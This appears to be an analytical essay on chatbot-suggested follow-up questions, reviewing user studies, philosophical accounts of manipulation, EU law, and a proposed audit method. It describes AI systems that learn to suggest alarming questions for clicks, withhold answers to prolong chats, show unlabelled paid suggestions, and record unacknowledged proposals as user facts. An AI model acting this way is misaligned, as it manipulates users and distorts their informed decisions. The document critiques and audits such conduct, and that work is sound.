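Users revealed personal data in about 60% of conversations where they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40% of those where they followed none. Part of this gap comes from how the conversations were labeled, since someone who gives their age because ChatGPT asked for it counts as both following a suggestion and revealing personal data.

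### Accepting a suggestion without saying yes

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) used a much narrower definition of a suggestion. It counted only proposals about how the chatbot would proceed, not advice for the user. Using AI models, the researchers found 395 such proposals in 9,410 answers, or about 4%. The answers came from 1,796 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs that users had agreed to share. Karnam and colleagues found suggestions in 42.9% of turns. The two sets of users differed, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap.

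Users went along with 200 of the 395 proposals, about half. They said so in only 37 cases, and in the other 163 they carried on with the proposed activity without comment. They changed 85 proposals, ignored 96 and rejected 14. People who carry on without comment may agree and see no need to say it, or they may hardly notice that the chatbot has chosen a direction for them.

An ignored proposal can also affect later conversations if a chatbot remembers it. The same researchers used simulated chat histories to test two personal agents, AI systems that store information about a user and carry out tasks for them. When the agents stored a proposal that the simulated user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. If a chatbot does this, a person who ignored a suggestion about low-carb diets might later get more suggestions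 based on an interest they don't have.

Chat logs contain even less evidence of what people finally decide or believe. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase, mostly of accommodation or travel. The chatbot offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message about the same purchase, and nobody said they had bought something, decided to buy it or given up.

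The advice may still have had an effect. In a survey of 2,338 US adults that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, and an AI labelled the conversations without a human check. Still, it is plausible that conversations often don't show what users went on to buy. The same problem applies to beliefs, because people have little reason to go back and tell a chatbot that they have changed their minds.

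### Questions as a form of persuasion

A chatbot's question can be persuasive even if the user doesn't answer it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations where nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about education, mental health, marketing and politics into opening questions, then had language models play both the user and the chatbot. They generated 6,000 conversations using 15 styles of user, five chatbot models and two sets of instructions. In half of the conversations, they told the chatbot to be persuasive.

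Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot messages contained at least one persuasive technique. But the list of techniques was so broad that explaining step by step why nicotine patches work counted as a "logical appeal".

The technique most relevant to suggested questions is "reflective thinking", which encourages people to examine their own reasons. In the researchers' example, a chatbot asks a smoker, "Is there something specific that's making you think about quitting now?" The question presupposes that the smoker is thinking about quitting, and answering it means coming up with reasons to quit. Reflective thinking appeared in about 21% of chatbot messages, compared with about 3% of the popular Reddit comments on the same topics.

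When the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, the figure fell to 3.7%. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the models became more assertive and did less to make people think. But the model that labelled the messages could list only three techniques for each, so it may have left out questions in messages that used more than three. In a test against two experts' labels, only 58% of the techniques it listed were correct.

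The audit probably missed most closing offers. One of the examples given to the labelling model ends by asking whether the user would like to explore which treatment might suit them. The example doesn't label this offer as persuasive, though it has room for two more labels. The audit also involved no real users, so it can't show whether any of the questions persuaded anyone.

### Shopping forms

ChatGPT's shopping tool asks about things like the shopper's budget and who the item is for before it makes detailed recommendations, according to Chain Store Age. OpenAI says the results are organic and that it never shares users' chats with retailers. These claims address whether sellers influence the recommendations, but the questions could still influence what shoppers think they need.

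That is more likely if ChatGPT also fills in the answers. Ptacek's *The Form Before the Answer* reports that 79% of 7,313 ChatGPT answers to shopping prompts in October 2026 came with a form, and 87% of those forms had every question already answered. For running shoes in the United States, the form usually started with a budget of $100 to $150. A shopper who had no budget in mind might take this as the normal price, even without submitting the form.

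Ptacek runs a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and there seems to be no independent count. The company also collected the answers automatically, so its figures don't show how often real shoppers change the preset choices. OpenAI could measure the effect of the starting budget by varying it randomly and recording what people choose.

### What users understand and want

*Examining how search engine users understand the production of Autocomplete suggestions* (2025) studies people's "folk theories" of autocomplete, their informal explanations of where the suggestions come from. A person's theory affects what they infer from a suggestion. For example, someone who thinks every suggestion comes from other people's searches may misread one that a chatbot has just written.

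*Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations* describes a survey of more than 400 people and interviews with 11. Participants had a good understanding of how popularity, wording and personalisation affect search results, but understood little about the role of recency or diversity. They also had mistaken ideas about whether websites can pay for a higher ranking.

Explanations may do little to correct such mistakes. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews earlier research in which the limited explanations that search engines provide did not seem to affect how people thought search worked. People valued explanations for complex or critical tasks but saw no need for them for simple ones. A note explaining why a suggestion appeared might therefore be more welcome under a question about vaccines than under one about film times.

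Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Interpreting algorithmic information cues*, asking how companies should moderate autocomplete. Participants broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. Many also wanted companies to act against fake news and stereotypes. Participants expected more moderation from search engines than from social media, but found it hard to say how companies should balance the quality of information against access to different viewpoints.

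Jhaver writes in Information Matters that participants also wanted to control suggestions themselves, and often asked for tools to block or mute them or filter out particular words. They liked being able to report bad suggestions, but all of them thought the reporting buttons were too hard to find. They also wanted to hear what happened to their reports and why. These tools would help with suggestions that people recognise as bad, but not with useful questions that are never suggested.

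Some people want more suggestions, as long as they can change them. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 people about apps that recommend videos and posts, and all 12 complained of repetitive content. Four had tried searching for something different and given up. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of." The interviews suggested that people need specific starting points they can accept, reject or adjust. A chatbot could let users edit a suggested question before sending it, which would also make it easier to remove a misleading assumption.

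Both sets of interviews were small, so they show what some people want but not how common those wishes are. They also can't show whether people notice suggestions influencing them in everyday use. Jhaver found that users don't see autocomplete as neutral, but those users were being interviewed about inappropriate suggestions, which would make anyone more alert to the problem. They might tap a suggestion the next day without thinking about where it came from.

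Researchers could test whether people notice this steering by letting them use a chatbot with suggestions, then showing them a list of their questions and asking which were their own idea. They could check the answers against the chat log to see which questions the chatbot had suggested. If people often claimed suggested questions as their own, they probably didn't notice the steering, though that wouldn't settle whether it was manipulative.

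## When a suggested question is manipulative

A suggested question can steer someone without manipulating them. Calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism, though many philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. They also disagree about what it is. Some define it as hidden influence, some as leading people into mistaken beliefs or feelings, and some as influencing people without caring whether they get good reasons. Whether a question that nobody meant to be misleading counts as manipulative, such as an alarming one that a system learned to show because it gets clicks, depends on the definition. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI systems even if nobody intended it, but only where significant harm is likely, so the ban doesn't cover most suggested questions.

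### Five cases

Suppose a chatbot has just explained what the Prevnar vaccine protects against, and one of these invented suggestions follows:

- **Plain question:** "Who should get this vaccine?"
- **False presupposition:** "Why does it cause so many side effects?" Assume that it causes few, and that the language model simply made a mistake.
- **Learned alarm:** "What are doctors not telling you about this vaccine?" The system shows this because similar questions got a lot of clicks.
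- **Unmarked ad:** "Can I get this vaccine at a pharmacy without an appointment?" A pharmacy chain paid for the question, but the button doesn't say so.
- **Withheld answer:** "There's one group of people who shouldn't have it. Want to know who?" The chatbot could have named the group in its answer.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies whether telling chatbot users about manipulation protects them, defines manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective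 they can't see.

The unmarked ad fits this account best. Users can read the question but can't see that a pharmacy chain paid for it, and the ad takes advantage of their habit of assuming that suggestions are chosen for relevance. With a clear label, the same question would be open persuasion. The false presupposition isn't manipulative, because nobody intended it. The withheld answer is a doubtful case because the user can see the temptation, and Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation is usually a failed attempt at manipulation.

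Even a plain question might be manipulative if the company exploited the question's position in the list. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly being manipulative, because the placement works through a bias that people don't notice. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people make informed decisions. Users tend to click the first suggestion, so a company that put a question first for that reason would be doing much the same as the cafeteria. Susser and colleagues accept that the benefits of manipulation can outweigh its harms, so the placement might still be justified.

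The main objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may feel guilty enough to cancel the trip even if she sees exactly what he is doing. In another example, a marketing expert approaching her 30th birthday keeps seeing ads for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

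Klenk also objects that this account makes manipulation depend on what the target fails to notice. If people could prevent manipulation by spotting it, they might seem partly to blame when they miss it, and governments might try to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't cover the father's case.

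### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. According to his 2018 survey, *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone focuses too much on something that matters little to their decision.

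The learned alarm could cause all three faults. A user might come to believe that doctors are hiding something, dwell on it and feel afraid. The false presupposition could also create a false belief. But Noggle's definition requires an attempt, and a model's mistake isn't an attempt to mislead, even if it has the same effect on the user as a lie. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, also reads Noggle's account as being about people who influence others intentionally.

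Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whose standards count. Suppose an employee approves the question about side effects because she believes the vaccine is dangerous. She isn't manipulating anyone if manipulation means inducing a belief that the influencer considers faulty, but she may be if it means inducing a belief that really is faulty. The second definition is easier to apply to chatbots, because it's unclear whether a language model considers anything faulty.

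The withheld answer is a problem for this account because the user's curiosity isn't faulty. If one group of people really shouldn't have the vaccine, it is reasonable to want to know which. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure that works through weakness of will. It would include someone who had decided to go to bed but kept accepting teasers.

### Indifference to good reasons

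Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which someone uses a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, without regard to whether the method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. Klenk later changed "carelessness" to "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the first word made people think of lazy manipulators, not cunning ones.

On this account, the wording of a suggestion matters less than why the company chose it. "Who should get this vaccine?" isn't manipulative if the company shows it because users need to know, but it is if the company shows it only because it expects a click and would just as readily have shown a useless question that was equally likely to get one. Real systems often fall in between. ByteDance, for example, trained its system to get clicks but also penalised meaningless suggestions.

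Klenk's account covers the withheld answer more easily than the other two accounts do. A chatbot that holds back a fact to prolong a conversation is concealing something the user has reason to know. The unmarked ad is a less clear case. If the pharmacy chain chose its question because walk-in vaccination is a good reason for patients to come, it wasn't indifferent to their reasons, even though it hid the payment.

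Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have to influence young children without giving them reasons. A plain question chosen because it gets clicks could therefore be manipulative in Klenk's sense and still be harmless. A critic would need to point to something else, such as deception or harm, to show that it was wrong.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

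Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition might include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. This doesn't require it to have a mind.
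- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people would have been better off if the system had not acted.

Each of these criteria is difficult to apply. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. Almost everyone is unaware of something about how an AI system works, and Carroll and colleagues don't think there is a general answer to which gaps in people's knowledge matter. Asking users whether a system influenced them may itself prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and deciding which changes in people are bad.

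The table applies the four accounts to the five cases.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty states (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference (Klenk) | Marks present (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | No | No | Only if chosen just for clicks | Perhaps incentive |
| False presupposition | No, because it was a mistake | Faulty belief, but no attempt | Only if nobody cared about accuracy | Probably harm |
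| Learned alarm | Only if seeking clicks counts as intent | Faulty emotion, but perhaps no attempt | Yes | Incentive, covertness, probably harm; intent unclear |
| Unmarked ad | Yes | Yes, if meant to pass as unpaid | Depends on why the advertiser chose it | Covertness, probably incentive |
| Withheld answer | Doubtful, because the bait is visible | Only if it inflates curiosity | Yes, if meant to prolong the conversation | Probably incentive, perhaps harm |

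### Systems that intend nothing

The hardest case is a system that was trained to get clicks and learned to suggest frightening questions because people clicked on them. It is hard because everyone at the company can truthfully deny wanting to frighten people.

One response is that manipulation requires intent, so nobody manipulated anyone. But a company could then escape blame by automating a tactic that would clearly be manipulative if an employee had chosen it. Another response is to drop the intent requirement, but then the model's mistake about side effects might also count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes compromises. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, while others would blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

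*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. The false presupposition is accidental if the model was just as likely to make a mistake in the vaccine's favour, but the learned alarm is not accidental, because the system shows it because of its effect on users. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish a system that does something harmful once, while trying out actions at random, from one that does it consistently.

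A developer could test for this. Carroll and colleagues describe research that identifies agents by whether they would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The developer could retrain the system on altered records in which alarming questions got no more clicks than others. If the system then stopped suggesting alarming questions, the extra clicks were probably why it had suggested them before. The test wouldn't show whether the system represents users' fear in any way, but the developer doesn't need to know that to see what the training rewards.

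I think the philosopher Marcia Baron offers the most convincing way to assign blame. She argues that you can manipulate someone without intending to lead them astray, if you want them to do something and are reckless about how you get them to do it. A company that wants clicks and never looks at how its system gets them fits this description. A company that had seen alarming questions win its A/B tests would be even harder to excuse, particularly since simulations have shown that training for engagement can produce systems that change their users.

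Sophie Gibert, another philosopher, takes the more radical view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, which would make the definition less important. For example, users might have a right to know that a pharmacy chain paid for a question, whether or not the tactic counts as manipulation. It is harder to say what right withholding the answer infringes, unless users are entitled to the most useful answer the chatbot can give.

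### Who controls the inquiry

Most of these accounts apply to one act of influence at a time. *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (Alfano, Carter and Cheong, 2018) looks at whole sequences of questions. It describes reasoning as asking and answering questions, where each question depends partly on earlier answers. A search engine that suggests a question and then answers it does both the asking and the answering for the user.

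They compare this to seduction, which they say begins when the seducer claims to know what someone is thinking. Someone who agrees becomes more open to a proposal about what to do next. Suggestions drawn from users' data can work the same way, and so can the categories on a website. The news site The Daily Caller listed only defence, education and energy under "The Issues". Three buttons below an answer about a vaccine could similarly give the impression that these are the three questions worth asking.

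In their main example, someone starts typing "alternative energy" into Google and, after typing "alt", sees the suggestion "alt right". Out of curiosity, the person clicks it and watches a news video about the white nationalist Richard Spencer. YouTube then automatically plays two more videos, the second posted by a white supremacist account.

Alfano and colleagues found these suggestions in real searches, but the person who follows them is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show that many people followed them or changed their minds as a result. The experiments with slanted video recommendations found mostly small effects on opinion. The comparison may fit chatbots better than search engines, though, because the same company often writes both the question and the only answer the user reads.

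Miller and Record argue that responsibility for misleading suggestions depends on what each party can realistically do. An individual searcher has almost no effect on what others see and usually doesn't know about that effect. Search companies can monitor and remove suggestions, so they bear most of the responsibility. Miller and Record want them to remove at least three kinds: suggestions planted by organised groups, damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, and suggestions that link specific people with bad qualities.

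None of these categories covers the false question about Prevnar's side effects, but their reasoning could. They argue that once a check becomes feasible, responsible people will usually be expected to do it. In 2017, they thought software was too insensitive to context to judge suggestions reliably. ByteDance now uses a language model to mark down meaningless suggestions, and companies could also use one to look for false presuppositions. It wouldn't catch them all, but companies have more responsibility than they did in 2017 because they can now check.

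### Three defences of suggested questions

A question can convey a false claim by taking it for granted, though a company might argue that a question asserts nothing and so can't mislead anyone. In the experiment with the robbery video, misleading questions increased false memories even when no feedback followed. A suggestion doesn't need to be a full question to mislead. Miller and Record describe how Google suggested "Ride" to people who typed "first woman in space". The first woman in space was the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova, and Sally Ride was the first *American* woman. Accurate statements can mislead as well. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real plane crashes to stop them boarding a flight.

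This defence is partly right. "Does this vaccine have serious side effects?" presupposes much less than "Why does it cause so many side effects?", and its answer can be no. It may still make someone suspect that the vaccine is dangerous, but a company that avoided every question that might worry people would also leave out questions patients need to ask.

Another defence, that users can ignore suggestions, is only partly right, because a short question right under the answer is hard not to read, even for users who don't click it. Miller and Record point out that people can't "unsee" a suggestion, such as one that gives away the plot of a television programme when they only wanted to know what time it was on. They also cite research in which people at first discounted a message from an unreliable source, then found it more persuasive later. Someone might dismiss a suggestion about a vaccine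 in the same way, then remember the claim after forgetting where it came from. Miller and Record didn't test this with autocomplete.

Being free to refuse also doesn't distinguish manipulation from innocent influence, because manipulation usually leaves people's options open, and taking them away is closer to coercion. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation therefore doesn't undermine people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Klenk and Hancock, agrees that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. Even if they are right, a person's free choice can rest on a false belief that someone deliberately gave them.

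Users' freedom to ignore a suggestion limits how much harm it can do, especially if they can turn suggestions off. This is a weaker defence of the unmarked ad, because users don't know to allow for a commercial motive. It is weakest when the company withholds an answer and offers it as a follow-up, because someone who ignores the offer doesn't learn who shouldn't have the vaccine.

The last defence is that any list of three questions has to leave out thousands of others, but that doesn't justify a company choosing questions because they frighten people or because someone secretly paid. Defenders of "nudges", subtle changes in how people see their options, similarly point out that supermarkets have to put something at eye level. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other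 passengers, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door.

Unlike supermarkets, chatbots can also show no suggestions at all, and ByteDance's system already withholds them in many unsafe conversations. But the defence is right that one missing question, such as how dangerous pneumococcal disease is, doesn't show that anyone manipulated the list, since there may have been no room for it. Omissions that consistently favour one side would be stronger evidence, as would records showing why the system left the question out. Miller and Record acknowledge that removing bad suggestions doesn't solve the problem of omissions, because users may assume that the remaining suggestions cover everything relevant.

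### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, all four of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
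4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the European Commission issued guidelines on it two days later, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The guidelines are not binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft did not require human intent to deceive. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

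A plain question would not meet these conditions. The learned alarm is the strongest candidate of the five, because an effect on behaviour is enough even if the company never wanted to frighten anyone. It could meet all four conditions if a chatbot repeatedly showed alarming questions to older people, some of them refused the vaccine as a result, and serious illness was a likely consequence. Click records alone wouldn't prove this, since the guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique and the change in behaviour. The Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a court could interpret that word more narrowly than the Commission does.

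A suggested question that presupposes something false could qualify as deceptive, but a single one is unlikely to change a decision and cause serious harm. An unmarked ad for a pharmacy usually wouldn't cause serious harm either, because someone who visits one pharmacy instead of another loses little. A hidden ad for a high-interest loan, shown to someone already in debt, would be a stronger case of manipulation.

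Withholding the answer normally wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The harm could be more serious if the user left without learning that they shouldn't have the vaccine, or if teasers took up a large part of their life. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that small harms can accumulate, as when people lose years to mindless scrolling. But it would be difficult to show that any particular closing offer had caused such a loss.

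### The ban on deceptive design

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It could cover the learned alarm even if nobody became ill, and perhaps the withheld answer if the company used such offers systematically. A single false presupposition would be a weaker case, because it is a mistake in one suggestion and not obviously a feature of the design. A plain question would again be allowed.

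But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. Social networks and online marketplaces are platforms, so Article 25 applies to TikTok's search suggestions. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search engines are a separate category from platforms, so that designation doesn't bring ChatGPT's suggestions under Article 25.

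The DSA does give OpenAI other duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the company must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. The risks include harm to public health, so a pattern of alarming suggested questions about vaccines should be relevant. It's less clear whether these duties cover suggestions below answers that don't involve a search. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply.

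Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive bans paid search results that don't clearly disclose the payment. Consumer law is therefore probably the most direct way to challenge the unmarked ad. However, a suggested question isn't quite a search result, and no court seems to have decided whether the ban covers it.

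## What non-manipulative suggestions require and how to audit them

Auditors can test suggested questions against a clear standard even though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They can check whether a question contains a false assumption, whether an advertiser paid for it and whether the chatbot held back part of its answer. Software can collect much of this evidence by running thousands of test conversations. Measuring the effect on beliefs is much harder, because it may take a randomised trial with tens of thousands of users, and usually only the company can run one.

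No regulator seems to have published such a standard for chatbots. These seven requirements address problems that came up in the experiments, the audits and the debate about manipulation.

| Requirement | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|
| No false or disputed presuppositions | Good evidence supports everything the question takes for granted |
| Coverage of the main considerations | Over a few turns, the suggestions raise the main points on an independent list, including reasons to doubt the answer |
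| No selection by expected clicks alone | Other criteria regularly change which suggestions appear |
| Payment disclosed | A label names the payer before the user clicks |
| Reason available | One tap shows what the suggestion is based on |
| Easy to turn off | One setting removes every kind of suggestion, permanently |
| No withheld answers | The answer includes what the user needs, and any offer says what it would add |

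A suggestion can fail one of these tests without being manipulative, but a company that knows about the failure and doesn't fix it is harder to defend.

### False and disputed presuppositions

An auditor can find what a question presupposes by looking for what anyone who answers it directly has to accept. Anyone who gives a reason in reply to "Why does it cause so many side effects?" accepts that the Prevnar vaccine causes many. "How common are side effects?" leaves this open, so a company can often fix the wording without dropping the subject. In the experiment with the robbery video, misleading questions increased false memories even without feedback, so it makes sense to check the wording of suggestions that people may never click. The checks would cost money, because a second model would have to examine each suggestion before it appeared. Neutral questions might also get fewer clicks.

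"Disputed" is harder to apply than "false", since someone disputes almost every claim. If any public disagreement counted, a chatbot couldn't suggest "How do vaccines prevent disease?", because some people deny that they do. The rule works better if only disagreement among people who know the evidence well counts, though someone still has to decide who those people are. On political and moral questions, there may be no experts both sides accept. A chatbot can then suggest asking *whether* a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers, instead of why it would.

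Even careful wording can raise suspicion. "Does this vaccine cause infertility?" presupposes nothing false, but someone who had never thought about it might start to worry. To detect that effect, auditors would have to show people the question and measure their beliefs, because analysing the question can't reveal it.

### Coverage, false balance and paternalism

A series of accurate answers can still mislead by omission, so suggestions should cover the main considerations. Three buttons can't cover them all at once, so the requirement should apply over several turns. At least one suggestion should also help the user test the answer they just read, because chatbots make mistakes that a novice can't easily spot. This takes the place of a button that could have led to something practical, such as where to get vaccinated.

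Inviting doubt about settled facts can create false balance. If a chatbot has just explained that vaccines don't cause autism, the suggestion "What do critics say?" makes the claim that they do look more credible than it is. "How did researchers test this?" is better, because it lets people check the answer without implying that experts disagree. Leung and Urminsky gave a similar warning about broadened answers. For Prevnar, "How well did it work in trials?" could bring up its weaknesses as well as its strengths, in proportion to the evidence.

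The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which considerations matter, and a person who only wants to know the price of a vaccine may not want a lesson about pneumonia. Companies would choose which questions to show even without this requirement, but that doesn't justify any particular list of considerations. Users could still type their own questions, and a company could reduce the problem further by applying the rule only to consequential subjects such as health, money and politics, and by publishing its list so that people can object to it.

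### Clicks, payment and explanations

A system that selects questions only by expected clicks will show alarming ones whenever it expects them to get more clicks. A non-manipulative system can still use clicks, because they are useful evidence of what people want. Baidu's developers found that human annotators' preferences often differed from users', so replacing clicks with expert opinion could make suggestions less useful.

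A company could evade the rule by adding a second criterion with almost no weight. To check for this, auditors could rank the same candidate questions twice, once by predicted clicks and once by the full score. If the top three questions are the same in both rankings in 99% of conversations, the second criterion makes almost no difference. The company would also have to stop always launching whichever version gets more clicks in an A/B test, because otherwise a version that meets the standard may never reach users.

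EU law offers a model for paid suggestions. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* requires companies to label ads clearly and disclose who paid for them and the main criteria for displaying them. But its main advertising rule, Article 26, applies to online platforms, so, like the ban on deceptive design, it may not cover ChatGPT's suggestions.

Labels may reduce advertising income, and they don't deal with indirect payment. A system might favour follow-up questions whose answers attract expensive ads. No advertiser would have paid for the question, but advertising income would still have determined what the user sees. The disclosure rule should cover this too, although outsiders couldn't detect it from the button.

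Information Matters reported that people interviewed about autocomplete wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion. Providing them is harder when a language model writes the question, because nobody can give a simple, reliable account of why the model produced those words. The model's own explanation might be plausible but unrelated to how it actually produced the question.

An explanation of a suggested question should state only facts the company can verify, for example: "An AI model wrote this question using your last message and your age. It is not based on other people's searches." This would at least discourage users from inferring that many people are asking the same thing. It also reveals nothing about the company's filters, which matters because companies worry that too much detail would help outsiders game their systems.

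### Off switches and withheld answers

A setting that turns off suggestions should cover closing offers as well as buttons, unlike the ChatGPT setting that TechRadar tested. This is probably the easiest of the seven requirements to meet, but a company could use it as an excuse by arguing that anyone who dislikes its suggestions can switch them off. Many people never open their settings. Turning suggestions off also wouldn't necessarily undo their earlier effects, just as switching off X's algorithm had no clear effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. People who turn suggestions off lose the useful ones too, so an important warning should never appear only in a suggestion.

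Withholding part of an answer is hardest to justify when the user gains nothing from the extra turn. In the cliffhanger experiment, people who heard about both views from the chatbot covered as many perspectives as those who got only a hint, and they finished sooner.

Every answer leaves out most of what a chatbot could say, and a complete one may be too long for anyone to finish, so an auditor needs a way to distinguish withholding from brevity. One test is whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable user does next. By this test, an answer about a vaccine should include who shouldn't have it, but the vaccine's history can wait for a follow-up. A suggested follow-up should also make clear what information it offers. People can judge whether they need the information from "Would you like the recommended ages?" but not from "There's one more thing you should know."

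The rule should allow a chatbot to withhold information when the user asks it to. A student who asks for a hint, for example, doesn't want the full solution.

### Collecting the suggestions

An audit starts with a sample of topics and user profiles. Auditors should draw the topics from a source they don't control, such as donated chat histories, so that they can't pick only embarrassing examples. The topics should include settled facts, contested judgements and purchases. For each topic, auditors can vary one thing about the user at a time, such as their age or whether they have expressed doubts about vaccines.

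Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of persuasion offers a useful method for simulating conversations. The researchers gave the simulated user and the chatbot separate instructions, one turn at a time, so that telling the user to be argumentative didn't also make the chatbot argumentative. They found that persuasive techniques varied much more by topic than by the user's style. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 53% of chatbot messages about mental health, compared with 20% overall. If a small pilot shows the same pattern for suggested questions, auditors should spend more of their budget on adding topics than on adding user styles.

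They also need to repeat each conversation, because a language model can suggest different questions each time. If an alarming suggestion appears in 5% of conversations that start in the same way, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

*10 repeats: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%*

*45 repeats: 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%*

An audit with 100 opening questions, four user profiles and 45 repeats would involve 18,000 conversations. Auditors should spread these over several weeks, since companies update their models and test different versions on different users. They should also use the same app or website as ordinary users, because the suggested questions may not appear when software connects directly to the underlying model.

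### Scoring the suggestions

Next, auditors compare the suggestions with questions that other people have written without seeing them. These writers should include specialists, people who have recently faced the decision in question, and people who disagree about it. Critics can dispute this baseline, as they can any other, so the auditors should publish it and let others repeat the comparison with their own questions.

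Suppose the writers give 3 points each to how dangerous pneumococcal disease is, how well the vaccine works and what side effects it has. They give 2 points to who should have it and 1 to the price. Three suggestions can therefore score at most 9. The three buttons in the original Prevnar example ask who should get the vaccine, why it causes so many side effects and which kinds of pneumonia it doesn't prevent. Their score is:

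*2 + 3 + 3 = 8 out of 9*

The questions score highly on coverage, even though one has a false presupposition, the two worth 3 points both draw attention to the vaccine's drawbacks, and none mentions the danger of the disease. Auditors should therefore record which way each question leans as well as scoring coverage.

They then code the presuppositions. Two people independently write down what each question takes for granted and check it against the evidence. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when false presuppositions are rare. Suppose each person flags 5 of 100 suggestions, but they flag only two of the same ones. They agree about 94 suggestions, mostly because both left them unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

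*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

*κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two people need clearer instructions. Poungpeth and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.85 when the researchers pooled all the techniques, but only 0.60 when each technique counted equally, probably because they agreed less about the rarer ones. Once human coders agree well enough, a language model can label the remaining suggestions, and the humans can check a sample of its labels.

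The buttons alone don't show what users will read, so auditors also need to follow suggestions for several steps. Haak and Schaer did this with autocomplete, but removed branches that were no longer about the politician they started with. They also dropped one former minister, Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions seemed to be about a footballer with the same name. A chatbot audit should keep branches that change topic, because it is partly meant to find out whether suggestions lead people away from their original question.

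Clicking every button for four rounds would produce 120 suggestions per conversation, or more than two million in total. Auditors can instead click one button at random in each round, which produces 12 per conversation. If they know how often real users click each position, they can choose buttons at the same rates.

For each answer, auditors record whether it is accurate, whether it corrects any false premise in the question and whether it leaves out something the user needs. After the last round, they check which of the main considerations the user would have read about. A good answer wouldn't excuse a misleading question, but it would reduce the harm to people who click on it.

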